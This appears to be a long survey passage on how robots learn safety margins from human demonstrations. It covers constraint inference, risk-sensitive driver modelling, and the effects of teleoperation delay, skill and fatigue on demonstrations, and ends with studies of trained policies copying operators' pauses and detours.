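*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) estimates how safe a state is from how much it resembles the states in the demonstrations, without trying to recover the constraint itself. Some earlier methods multiply such estimates along a whole route, which can be very strict. A route of 100 steps, each rated 99% safe, scores only 37%. A large reward can also cause the opposite failure by making a route attractive despite several doubtful steps.

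The new method, SafeQIL, scores each step separately, giving the ordinary task reward for a familiar state and a penalty for an unfamiliar one. It also discourages the program from assigning an unfamiliar state a higher value than the most similar demonstrated state. This gives a robot that has strayed an incentive to return to familiar states.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with several other methods, including SAC, which ignores the constraints, and VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the cost of safety violations.

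| Task | People | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 |
| Push an object | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 |

On the button task, VICRL had half the violations of SafeQIL but failed the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute such failures to excessive constraints. SafeQIL balanced safety and reward better, though its reward was also negative and its violation cost varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 73. People had no violations in any task, and on the button and push tasks they also earned far more reward than either constrained learner. Caution did not prevent people from doing those two tasks well, so the learners had probably copied how caution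 looks without learning what made it safe.

A score based on resemblance also cannot recognise excess caution. A safe shortcut that nobody took looks as unfamiliar as a dangerous one.

### Measuring a driver's attitude to risk

A constraint either forbids or allows an action, but much human caution is a matter of degree. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes people maximise their average reward, so it can explain a wide safety margin only as a strong dislike of being close to the hazard. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) allow for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, and infer how much.

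They use coherent risk measures, which turn an uncertain cost into a single number and meet four conditions:

- An option that never costs more than another cannot count as riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the number by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the number.
- Two risks together count as no worse than the sum of the two separately.

The ordinary average and the worst possible cost both meet these conditions. Conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%, lies between them.

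Suppose a driver can follow the car ahead at a short gap or a long one. The short gap usually carries no penalty, but there is a 10% chance that the car ahead brakes hard, which carries a penalty of 20. The long gap always carries a penalty of 3 for lost time.

| Outcomes the driver averages | Short gap | Long gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3 | Short |
| Worst 50% | 4 | 3 | Long |
| Worst 20% | 10 | 3 | Long |
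| Worst 10% | 20 | 3 | Long |

A driver who averages all outcomes is risk-neutral and takes the short gap. A driver who considers only the worst 20% of outcomes takes the long gap, because half of those outcomes for the short gap have a cost of 20 and the other half have no cost, for an average of 10.

That driver would behave the same if she were risk-neutral but believed that the car ahead brakes hard half the time. This holds generally, because every coherent risk measure equals the highest average loss over some set of altered probabilities. The same measure can describe someone who knows the odds and dislikes bad outcomes, or someone who overestimates the danger, so it does not show whether a wide gap reflects a preference or a mistaken belief.

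Singh and colleagues tested the approach on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants followed a car that made a random manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. It carried on, accelerated or braked with a probability of 30% each, and changed lane with a probability of 10%. The researchers told participants about the manoeuvres but not their probabilities, and asked them to follow as closely as possible without a collision. After a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it. Everyone faced the same sequence of manoeuvres.

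One participant stayed about six car lengths behind the lead car. The model represented this person as believing the leader would brake with a probability between 50% and 85%, when the true figure was 30%. Another stayed about three car lengths behind and appeared risk-neutral. A third seemed to put very little weight on braking and to be unsure how often the leader would accelerate, but still slowed down in advance several times. Including attitudes to risk improved predictions of the following distance for all ten participants, by 3% to 22%, with the largest gains for the more cautious drivers.

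The most cautious participant shows why the risk measure was needed. Adding it improved predictions of this driver's behaviour by 22%, even though the inferred preferences, such as how much the driver minded falling behind, stayed nearly the same. The risk-sensitive model's errors came mostly when the cars were far apart, where it predicted braking too early. In a close call with the cars less than four lengths apart, it gave braking a probability of about 89%, while the risk-neutral model rated closing the gap further as more likely.

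Two people given the same instructions and following the same erratic car kept gaps that differed by a factor of two. Much of that difference must come from the drivers, but it may not all reflect their attitudes to risk. A participant unused to the pedals might have kept further back for that reason, and this would have appeared in the model as risk aversion. One minute of driving is also limited evidence, and people may take different risks in a simulator because a crash there hurts nobody.

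The study also leaves open which style a car should copy. Models are scored on how accurately they predict each driver, so reproducing a needlessly wide gap counts as much as reproducing a sensible one. Averaging the two drivers would produce a gap of 4.5 car lengths, which suits neither attitude. A designer who adjusted a learned attitude for a car's faster reactions would still have to decide whose attitude to use. That decision depends on how often each style leads to collisions and how much delay is worth accepting to prevent them.

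### Extra care and slow movement as signals

A person's route may not show whether they are avoiding a nuisance or a disaster. If the detour is short, someone will take the same path round a puddle as round a hole. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) addresses this ambiguity by using the person's level of care as a second signal, with extra care indicating that a possible outcome is catastrophic.

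Careful behaviour can show how bad a person thinks a slip would be. Suppose that walking carefully takes 1 point of effort and reduces the chance of slipping from 5% to 1%. Care is then worthwhile only if a slip is worse than losing 25 points. A person who takes care beside the hole but not beside the puddle therefore judges a slip to be worse than that at the hole but not at the puddle, even though the two paths have the same shape.

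The experiment in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* used a small grid with a cliff. The program received carefulness as an explicit input, so it did not have to detect care from movement. One author provided the human data in ten runs. The experiment supports the idea that a clear signal of care would be useful, but people at work do not normally announce when they are being careful.

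Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, look for the signal in speed. People tend to slow down when a movement needs accuracy, so the method infers a need for precision where the demonstrator moves slowly:

needed precision = 1 / average speed

collision risk = needed precision × uncertainty of the policy

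A second version adds the standard deviation of speed to the average before dividing, because speed also varies less in narrow places. The researchers measure uncertainty by training several policies on the same data and seeing how much their actions differ. The robot asks a person to take control when the estimated risk passes a threshold. It can therefore continue through open space at a level of uncertainty that would make it ask for help in a narrow gap.

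The tests with people are more informative than the simulations, where the demonstrator was a program written to slow down in narrow places, so the link between speed and precision was built in. Four people with robotics experience taught a real arm to reach a shaft among obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. Every training attempt succeeded on both tasks with the speed signal, compared with about 40% with policy uncertainty alone. When the robot then worked by itself, it succeeded on 83% of attempts at the first task and 85% at the second after training with the average-speed version, compared with 43% and 55% after training with policy uncertainty alone.

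The conditions suited the method because the participants practised until they succeeded repeatedly and the arm followed their hands directly, so they largely chose its speed. The joystick operators in Li and colleagues' study slowed down because they had to switch modes, and this method would have wrongly marked those places as delicate.

A demonstrator's carefulness and slowness help the program infer danger only if they vary with it. If a timid demonstrator takes as much care beside a puddle as beside a hole, the program infers that both are catastrophic.

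When a robot infers the precision a task needs from a person's speed, the effect of timidity depends on whether the person still varies their speed. Someone who does everything at half speed doubles every estimate of needed precision. If the designer sets the threshold so that the riskiest fifth of that person's recorded states exceed it, roughly as Oh and Matsubara did in simulation, the doubling doesn't change which states exceed it. But someone who moves at 2 cm per second through open space and narrow gaps alike gives no information about precision, so the robot has to rely on its own uncertainty alone. Designers who speed up recordings where little precision seems necessary also depend on people slowing down where precision matters.

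A tired demonstrator causes a different error, because their care changes with time as well as with the scene. If an operator slows down over a long session, whatever they handle last appears delicate. It is more dangerous if a tired operator stops taking care beside a hole, because the program may infer that falling in is only a nuisance. Comparing each speed with the operator's recent average would correct for gradual slowing, but it would not restore the missing care.

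### When a supervisor takes over

A person can also show where a limit lies by stopping a machine. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watches a program learn to play video games and blocks any action they judge catastrophic. The program receives a penalty for trying it. A comparison program that received the penalty without being blocked could not avoid catastrophes completely, because it had to cause some to learn that they were bad. Two of the authors acted as supervisors, so the limits were their own judgements.

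The point at which a supervisor decides to take over reflects a personal safety margin, but reaction time distorts the recording of it. Suppose an arm is moving towards a glass at 10 cm per second. The supervisor decides to step in at 15 cm but takes half a second to react, so the recording shows a takeover at 10 cm. At 20 cm per second, the same decision produces a takeover at 5 cm. A program that treats the recorded distance as the limit would infer that a faster arm may go closer to the glass. A program that treats everything before the takeover as acceptable would include the distance the arm travelled after the supervisor had decided to step in. A more nervous supervisor who decides at 25 cm would take over 10 cm farther from the glass at either speed.

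Stepping in early makes training safer but can leave the robot less capable. In one simulation by Oh and Matsubara, a supervisor program intervened before failures as a robot learned to pass through narrow gaps. The resulting policy succeeded on 60% of attempts by itself, while the other interactive methods reached between 79% and 100%. Oh and Matsubara explain that this conservative supervisor kept intervening in the same area. The robot learned only from the moments when the supervisor was in control, so it had few examples from anywhere else.

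If the robot decides when to ask for help, a person doesn't have to watch it all the time. The threshold for asking then depends on how cautious the designer is. In the tests on the real arm, Oh and Matsubara set it so that half of the training states required human control.

A takeover also removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. If the supervisor takes control when the arm is 10 cm from the glass, nobody finds out whether it would have stopped safely at 6 cm. Supervisors who always step in early never learn when they didn't need to, and more recordings of them will not reveal the required margin. Researchers could replay those moments in a simulator with the robot left in control and count how many end in contact.

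## How delay, skill and fatigue change what operators demonstrate

Experiments can help show whether an operator slowed down because of the glass, delay in the camera feed or fatigue. For example, a researcher can delay the camera feed without moving the glass. These experiments measure how operators behave before anyone trains a policy on their demonstrations.

### Why operators stop and wait

In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people grasp a small block with a simple remote manipulator that responded up to 3.2 seconds late. The operators did more than slow down. As *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* describes it, they made a move, waited to see the result, made a correction and waited again until they had finished. Researchers call this the move-and-wait strategy. People follow it so consistently that a formula predicts their times. In simplified form:

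time with delay = time without delay + number of moves × (reaction time + delay) + delay

Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without delay and needs four corrective moves, and the operator reacts in 0.2 seconds. With a 3-second delay, the task takes 10 + 4 × 3.2 + 3 = 25.8 seconds, and the operator spends most of that time waiting.

Waiting is a sensible response to delay. Imagine an arm moving towards a glass at 10 cm per second, with half a second between a command and the picture of its result. Between the moment the operator should stop the arm and the moment it stops, it travels 5 cm because of the delay and another 2 cm because of the operator's reaction time. An operator who moves continuously has to leave 7 cm for this alone. Slowing to 2 cm per second reduces it to 1.4 cm, and moving in short steps with a pause after each nearly removes it. A robot that runs the learned policy on its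 own computer, with fresh images, has almost no delay to allow for, so the pauses only cost it time. (If its computer takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the arm still travels 2 cm in the meantime, and a little of the caution remains useful.)

Waiting also seems to preserve accuracy. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, Pennington (1983) had four people align a probe with a series of holes using a simulated arm. They moved and waited at every delay he tested, from 0.25 to 2 seconds. With the easier of two sets of controls, the task took about 137 seconds without delay and another 145 seconds for each second of delay. Accuracy did not change. However, Pennington had told the operators that accuracy mattered more than speed, and people in a hurry might have given up some accuracy to save time.

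Delay slows some parts of a task more than others. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested three people on stacking blocks, moving a peg and fitting a plate over a peg, with and without a 3.5-second delay. The delay increased the share of total time spent on final positioning. On a delayed system, Oh and Matsubara's method of inferring precision from slowness would probably still identify where precision is needed, but it would overestimate how much.

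Much shorter delays also affect operators. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a team at the robot maker AgiBot had operators move a simulated arm to random targets as quickly as they could. The system had a built-in delay of about 33 milliseconds, and the team added more. For a 2 cm target, the average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800. Reducing the total delay further once it was below about 100 milliseconds helped little.

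Each average comes from only ten trials, but the three lie close to a straight line, as the formula predicts. Waiting accounts for only part of the extra time, because operators also overshot the target and had to reverse. Recordings from such a system therefore contain both pauses and unnecessary movement. The same team found that a trained robot repeats some of these.

### Delays too short to notice

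Operators become careful when they notice a delay, but a shorter delay may make them less accurate without making them careful. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) tested students on simulated suturing with delays from 0 to 300 milliseconds and analysed the results of seven of them. Completion time rose over the whole range, but stitch placement errors rose significantly only between 0 and 100 milliseconds. At 200 and 300 milliseconds, many participants alternated between moving and waiting.

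Ichihara and Miura conclude that people lost precision without noticing at delays up to 150 milliseconds, but recognised the problem and adjusted at longer delays. Their brain measurements support this only in part. In a region that combines sight with hand position, activity changed from 150 milliseconds on the left side of the brain, but over the entire range of delays on the right. The study also had only seven participants, too few to show that errors had stopped rising. Still, there are signs from other work that some people do not notice such delays. *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* reports that when surgeons operated on pigs with delays of up to 200 milliseconds, the supervising surgeons tended to give lower ratings at 150 milliseconds or more, while the operating surgeons' ratings showed no marked difference.

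A system with a 100-millisecond delay could produce worse evidence about safety margins than one with a 250-millisecond delay, if operators pause often at the longer delay but make imprecise passes at the shorter one without realizing it. An engineer can see the pauses in the recordings, but the imprecise passes don't look unusual.

Skill can hide the effect of delay. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people with different amounts of surgical experience performed four tasks with a surgical robot. Those with experience of robotic surgery did at least as well with delays of up to 100 milliseconds as those without that experience did with no delay. The same speed in a recording could therefore come from an expert working with a delay or a less experienced operator working without one.

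### What practice removes

Over five to seven weeks of continuous data collection, six AgiBot operators went from about 180–400 successful items per hour of effective work to 790–1,030. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* puts the improvement at roughly 2 to 4.5 times their initial level. The slowest starting rate works out to about 20 seconds per item, and the fastest final rate to about 3.5 seconds. Judging from the company's logs, one reason may be that novices tend to move one part of the robot's body at a time, while experienced operators overlap the movements.

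These figures show that the same operator can work at very different speeds within two months of data collection. A designer who labels recordings by operator but not by date would mistake the change from a beginner's pace to an expert's for ordinary variation in that person's work. The figures measure output, so they don't show whether the operators also began to pass closer to obstacles.

Better controls can save as much time as weeks of practice. AgiBot's team timed how long it took to pick something up from the floor and place it on a table behind the robot. The median was 35.7 seconds when the operator had to switch one set of hand controllers between the robot's body parts. It fell to 16.7 seconds when software coordinated the waist and the operator steered the base and head with a headset.

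Repeating a task both by hand and by remote control helps show which differences come from inexperience. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) did this with the kind of instrument surgeons use inside the eye. The medians below come from the fourth attempt.

| | By hand | Teleoperated | Did the gap narrow with practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 37 s | 111 s | Yes, by about 27 s per trial |
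| Separate movements | 16.5 | 58 | Yes, by about 14 per trial |
| Speed of the tip | 1.2 mm/s | 0.3 mm/s | Not detectably |
| Length of path | 79 mm | 63 mm | Not detectably |

Over four attempts, the operators made fewer and fewer extra stops and starts, so a designer could expect fewer from the same people a week later. Their speed stayed low, which suggests that the device or deliberate care caused it, though speed may simply improve too slowly to show in four attempts. The operators took a shorter path under remote control than by hand, so wandering does not explain their slowness. A designer would therefore rate these recordings above the work done by hand if judging by path length, but far below it if judging by speed.

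People also learn to cope with delay itself. *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery* reports that four operators using a surgical robot with a 700-millisecond delay took an average of 157 seconds in their first session, 99 in their second and 107 in their third. With a 100-millisecond delay, their times hardly changed (62, 61 and 60 seconds). Part of the slowness in early recordings from a badly delayed system therefore comes from unfamiliarity, and can disappear with practice even if the delay stays the same.

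### The detours of beginners

Many learning methods treat a beginner's mistakes as random noise added to a good demonstration. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, examined what beginners really do. They recruited 40 passers-by in a university atrium and gave them up to three minutes to practise with a robot arm and a game controller. Each person then had one attempt at picking up a jar and pouring a topping onto ice cream. Two robotics experts replayed the recordings in a simulator and marked four kinds of detour, and a third expert checked them:

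- exploration, when the person tried out controls in ways irrelevant to the task
- mistakes, which did nothing for the task or set it back
- pauses of a second or more
- alignment, when the person moved the arm back and forth to line it up with a target

Of the 40 people, 33 succeeded. The average demonstration contained about 14 detours, which took up about 40 of its 84 seconds (48%). Removing failed attempts would leave most of these detours in the data.

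Fang and colleagues argue that the detours follow the structure of the task. About half of the exploration and 59% of the mistakes happened within four seconds of a change between stages. But the task had seven stages, and four seconds on either side of six changes would cover up to 48 of the 84 seconds, so these figures may be little more than chance would produce. The pattern in space is clearer, with 73% of alignments beginning and ending within 10 cm of a jar or the cup. This is partly true by definition, since an alignment had to bring the arm closer to a target, but it does show that beginners make this effort where accuracy matters. An alignment also leaves the arm better placed than before, so deleting it from the data would remove the correction that made the grasp succeed along with some useless movement.

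Participants could combine movements, unlike the joystick operators in Li and colleagues' study, but they used only one direction of control for 75% of the time the robot was moving. Fang and colleagues suggest that combining movements takes more mental effort. A designer therefore can't assume that a better controller will eliminate slow, segmented motion.

Some of a beginner's difficulty comes from what they can see. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues had 18 novices use a simulated five-fingered hand to put a mug in a box. One group saw the whole hand, which hid part of the scene. The other two groups saw only dots at the fingertips and joints. One of these groups saw all the dots highlighted, and the other saw only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. Each novice practised until they had succeeded 20 times,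 then made 100 attempts. Four experts did the same with the whole hand visible.

| What the operator saw | Success | Distance the wrist moved | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, whole hand | 53% | 2.01 m | 79 |
| Novices, all dots highlighted | 59% | 2.03 m | 78 |
| Novices, thumb and index finger highlighted | 74% | 2.00 m | 67 |
| Experts, whole hand | 90% | 1.55 m | 63 |

Operators succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts with the display that highlighted two fingers, compared with 320 with the whole-hand display. Each group had only six people, and their results varied so much that the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The highlighted dots also grew brighter near the mug, and that hint may have helped as much as the clearer view.

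No display shortened the novices' wrist paths, which were about 30% longer than the experts' in every group. The display may have helped novices succeed, but it did not make them move like experts. Yamaguchi and colleagues did find that the jerkiness of the novices' wrist motion varied less between attempts with the dots. With two fingers highlighted, it varied about as little as the experts' did.

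Another way to change what beginners demonstrate is to tell them what they did wrong. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, built a system that reviews each recording as soon as it ends. It checks for stalls, jerky motion, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, and joints near their limits, then writes advice for the next attempt. In a check on 100 recordings, it caught 24 of 28 failures. Three novices then tried it with a humanoid robot. On a task that involved passing an object from one hand to the other, they averaged the following over 30 attempts:

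| Operator | Feedback | Time | System's quality score (out of 10) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 45 s | 8.2 | 67% |
| 2 | No | 72 s | 5.6 | 53% |
| 3 | Yes | 51 s | 9.4 | 87% |

With only three operators, individual differences could explain all of these results. The same system gave the advice and scored quality, so a higher score mainly shows that the operator followed the advice. Completion time is a more independent measure, and the fastest operator had no feedback on this task.

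Feedback like this changes how cautious the demonstrations are, as well as how skilled. The system takes its thresholds from expert demonstrations, so it teaches beginners to match the experts, including any habits they have. It also penalizes stalls, so a beginner who keeps stopping to check that a cup is secure may learn not to, even when the cup needs checking.

### What happens over a long session

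Fatigue is the least well measured of these influences. AgiBot's team timed how long people could work before they reported discomfort, with nine sessions for each type of display. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports averages of 62 minutes for an ordinary screen, 63 for a 3D screen and 19 for a virtual-reality headset. The 3D screen and headset averages each leave out two short sessions, which for the headset ended after 3 and 8 minutes. With those sessions included, the averages fall to about 54 minutes for the 3D screen and about 16 for the headset.

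The discomfort figures are useful for planning shifts, but they don't show when demonstrations have become too poor to trust. An operator may keep working carefully with a headache, or feel fine while drifting closer to obstacles for half an hour.

Other researchers mention fatigue without measuring its effects. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FieldGen*, write that operators suffer cognitive fatigue in long sessions and settle into stereotyped movements. In their two-hour test, an operator spent 27% of the time actually collecting data with ordinary teleoperation, compared with 67% with their partly automated method. They report averages for the session, not whether the operator's work got worse during it. In preliminary tests, Black found that fatigue was the most troublesome effect of long, complicated tasks with delay, so he chose simpler tasks. Ichihara and Miura gave people a five-minute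 break after every five trials. These precautions are sensible in a study of delay, but they remove the conditions of a full shift of data collection.

Operators usually improve during a short session, which makes any fatigue harder to see. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of operators controlled a humanoid robot together over four blocks of trials. On the harder of two tasks, their times fell by about 25% per block, and five of the eight failures came in the first block. On the easier task, times barely changed. The operators could have been tiring throughout, with practice more than making up for it.

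Brain measurements don't settle the matter either. *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* illustrates the difficulty.

A 2020 study recorded the brain waves of people learning to operate a simulated robot in space. One measure of mental workload fell over the first few trials, which the researchers had expected to happen either if people were learning or if they were becoming too tired to put in as much effort.

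Delay and fatigue may also reinforce each other. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026) found that network problems lengthened tasks and that operators reported more frustration, effort and physical demand. Completion time correlated only modestly with physical demand (0.38). An operator on a poor connection may still tire sooner, and the recordings would then contain the effects of both delay and fatigue.

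None of these studies shows how clearances, errors or speed change over a long shift. To find out, a researcher could wait until operators had stopped improving, then have them repeat the same obstacle task at intervals through the day. A rest before the last few attempts would help to separate fatigue from skill as the cause of any change, because rest should reduce tiredness but not skill.

Such a test would need to compare the spread of clearances as well as their averages. Suppose that operator A clears an obstacle by 12 cm on average all day, but that the standard deviation grows from 2 cm in the morning to 3 cm by the afternoon. The share of passes closer than 5 cm would rise roughly fortyfold, from about 0.02% to 1%, but 50 afternoon passes would probably not include a single one that close.

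### Gripping harder than necessary

People usually hold an object somewhat harder than they need to, as a margin against slipping. Friction sets the minimum. If a thumb and finger hold an object of weight *W*, and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, each has to press with a force of at least

*W* / (2*μ*)

A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.8 when the glass is dry, each of two fingers has to press with at least 1.8 newtons to hold it. Someone who presses with 2.5 newtons has a margin of about 0.7. If the glass gets wet and the coefficient falls to 0.4, the minimum rises to 3.7 newtons, and the glass slips out of the same grip.

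A person holding a glass can feel it begin to slip and tighten their grip, so a small safety margin is enough. A remote operator who feels nothing has to wait until the slip is visible, so it makes sense to squeeze a sturdy object much harder than necessary. If the object is fragile, the operator has to judge by eye how firmly to hold it without dropping or breaking it, and will probably slow down. A robot with touch sensors in its fingers wouldn't need the extra force or the slower pace.

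Copying the grip force would be wrong even if the operator could feel everything. A rubber fingertip with a friction coefficient of 1.2 needs only 1.2 newtons to hold the dry glass, so a person's 2.5 newtons would be about twice the minimum.

Substitutes for touch have had limited success. Yamaguchi and colleagues' brightening dots cannot convey grip force or slip. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*, the largest estimated effect of contact feedback on operators' times was 16%, less than the effect of one block of practice. However, feedback could make someone's grip gentler without making them faster, so time is not the best measure of whether it helps.

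The operator may not choose the force at all. AgiBot's team compared two ways of controlling an arm, with an experienced operator making 30 attempts at each task. Under position control, the arm tries to reach the commanded position exactly. If the operator's hand strays slightly from the arc of a door, the arm pushes against the hinge. Under force control, it gives way. These are the highest contact forces in representative recordings, which include pushing and pulling as well as grip:

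| Task | Position control | Force control |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 11 N | 12 N |
| Opening a door | 121 N | 35 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 94 N | 29 N |

Success at opening the door also rose from 83% to 100% under force control. The 121 newtons, about the weight of a 12 kg load, came from a stiff arm and a small error in position. If a designer treated the recorded forces as the expert's judgement of how hard to pull a door, the robot would learn to pull more than three times as hard as the task required.

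## Which operator habits trained robots reproduce

An operator's pauses and detours affect a robot's safety margins only if the trained robot reproduces them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to vary the demonstrations, train a policy on each version and measure how the robot moves.

### Detours and shaky motion

AgiBot's team did this with a two-armed robot that moved blocks, first with its right arm and then with its left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each. One set was clean. In the others, 20, 50 or 80 of the demonstrations contained pauses and detours like those that delay and awkward controls cause. These flawed demonstrations had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when motion is shaky). *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* gives these averages:

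| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path, demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path, robot (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk, robot (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time, robot (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

From the clean set to the 80% set, the average path grew by 0.215 m in the demonstrations and 0.194 m in the robot's runs (before rounding), so the policy reproduced about 90% of the added distance. Jerk rose by 2.17 in the demonstrations but only 0.98 in the robot's runs, about 45% of the increase. The robot also took 7.3 seconds longer, an increase of 29%. Its path grew by 20% and its speed while moving hardly changed, so the longer path explains at most about 5 of those seconds, and the robot spent the rest waiting.

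The difference may arise because random shaking partly cancels out in training, while detours with a common direction do not. But the averages don't show whether the robot made a small detour on every run or a full detour on most of them. Either is possible, because the policy was π0.5, a large pretrained model that samples its actions. If the detours had been wide passes round a vase, a designer would need to know which had happened, because a robot that made the full detour only on most runs would sometimes pass as close as the least careful operator.

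Smooth motion does not reliably indicate clean training data. With 20% detours, the robot's jerk was almost the same as with clean data, but the robot already took 13% longer. The policy plans a short batch of movements and carries it out before planning the next. The average change of speed between batches rose from 36% to 58%. AgiBot's team suspects that pauses and corrections pair the same situation with more varied actions, which makes successive batches less consistent. The operators' pauses did not translate directly into pauses by the robot, whose brief slowdowns went up and down in number across the four policies. Reversals of direction roughly tripled between the cleanest and the most flawed data.

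The experiment covered one task and one policy model, and AgiBot's team warns that some of its data-quality tests rest on a single training run. The rise in path length is steady enough to believe, but the 90% and 45% figures may not hold for other robots. A policy would probably copy an unnecessarily wide pass around a vase about as faithfully as any other detour, but the team didn't test this because it measured path length, not clearance.

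### Robots that never start

Even a harmless habit, such as waiting a moment before moving, can stop a robot from working at all. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to make a low-cost arm put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One operator recorded all the demonstrations, which lasted 17 seconds on average and typically began with 2.8 seconds of stillness.

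Diffusion Policy trained on these recordings failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. Cowling then cut the opening pause from the same demonstrations and trained the policy again. This time it failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, and nine of those failures came from models trained on only 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 in 110 attempts to 49 in 150.

The operator always resumed moving after a pause, which the policy usually failed to do. The camera image is much the same at the start of the pause as at the end. If the policy responds to that image by holding still, the next image is the same again, and the arm can stay there until time runs out.

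This stalling is worse than a faithful copy of the operator's pauses would produce. Diffusion Policy carried out 24 steps at a time, which took 0.8 seconds. For about 27% of the frames in a typical 84-frame pause, the operator started moving within the next 24 steps. A learner that chose recorded responses in proportion to their frequency would therefore still be motionless after 10 seconds only about 2% of the time.

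Cowling suggests that the policies differ partly because of how far ahead they predict. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps, so from any of the first 36 frames of a typical pause, it has only stillness to predict. ACT, which predicts 100 steps, always has some movement to predict, and it never froze. SmolVLA, a compact pretrained model that predicts 50 steps, failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts. But π0.5 also predicts 50 steps and never froze, so prediction length can't be the whole explanation. ACT and π0.5 started in all 610 of their combined attempts, although Cowling had trained both on the untrimmed recordings.

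ACT still learned some of the habit. On the placements Cowling used for every policy, ACT's median delay before moving grew from 0.6 seconds with 12 demonstrations to 1.3 seconds with 200. It seems to have learned more of the pause from more data, as one would expect when the operator pauses every time.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed models on different days and not always with the same random starting points. A change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the difference, because an untrimmed control tested alongside the trimmed models froze in 9 of 10 attempts. But two untrimmed models retrained with a slightly different procedure froze in only 8 of 20 attempts. Untrimmed models also started more often in brighter light, in 16 of 50 attempts rather than 2 of 50.

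Chance in training also affects how often a model fails to start. Cowling trained four SmolVLA models on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random numbers used in training. In ten attempts each, they failed to start 8, 7, 4 and 0 times. A designer who tested only the last model would have had no reason to suspect the pause was a problem.

### Pauses that mark difficult steps

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when designers try to delete every pause from the demonstrations, in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*. They used a simulated two-armed robot and nine tasks, such as putting a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations for each. The operators often paused or made very small movements just before a grasp or an insertion, and policies trained on these recordings tended to get stuck in the same places.

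Idling occurred in 84.9% of the episodes in which the main policy failed. It did not necessarily cause those failures, since a robot may also stop moving after it has knocked the glass over. The policy's predicted actions varied about a sixth as much during idling as at other times, so it was repeating the same ineffective movement rather than switching between options.

The researchers removed small actions from the training data and made the robot carry out 40 steps instead of 20 before looking again. Idling fell to 3.5% of failures, but the robot's success rate often dropped. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small actions had made the movement precise. Because the researchers made both changes at once, some of the drop may have come from the longer stretches without looking, which make a robot slower to correct its mistakes.

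Nudging the robot when it stalled worked better than changing the data. In simulation, moving the arms slightly back towards their starting position raised success by an average of 4.4 percentage points. A similar nudge raised success by 15 to 35 points on a real robot hand plugging in a connector, with 20 trials per method. These gains are better evidence that idling lowered the robot's success rate than the 84.9% figure is.

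The real hand had learned from a program that did not pause, so its stalls could not have come from a hesitant operator. Chen and colleagues attribute them to differences between simulation and reality. A robot that stops in front of a glass may therefore be failing to recognise the scene rather than copying someone's caution.

A filter that removes slow motion would delete both Cowling's opening pause and the small movements before a grasp. The pause did not affect the ball or the basket, so it was noise and deleting it helped, but the small movements were part of doing the task well. A filter based on speed alone cannot separate the two, but one that also uses where in the task the slowness occurs might.

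### Hesitation that gathers information

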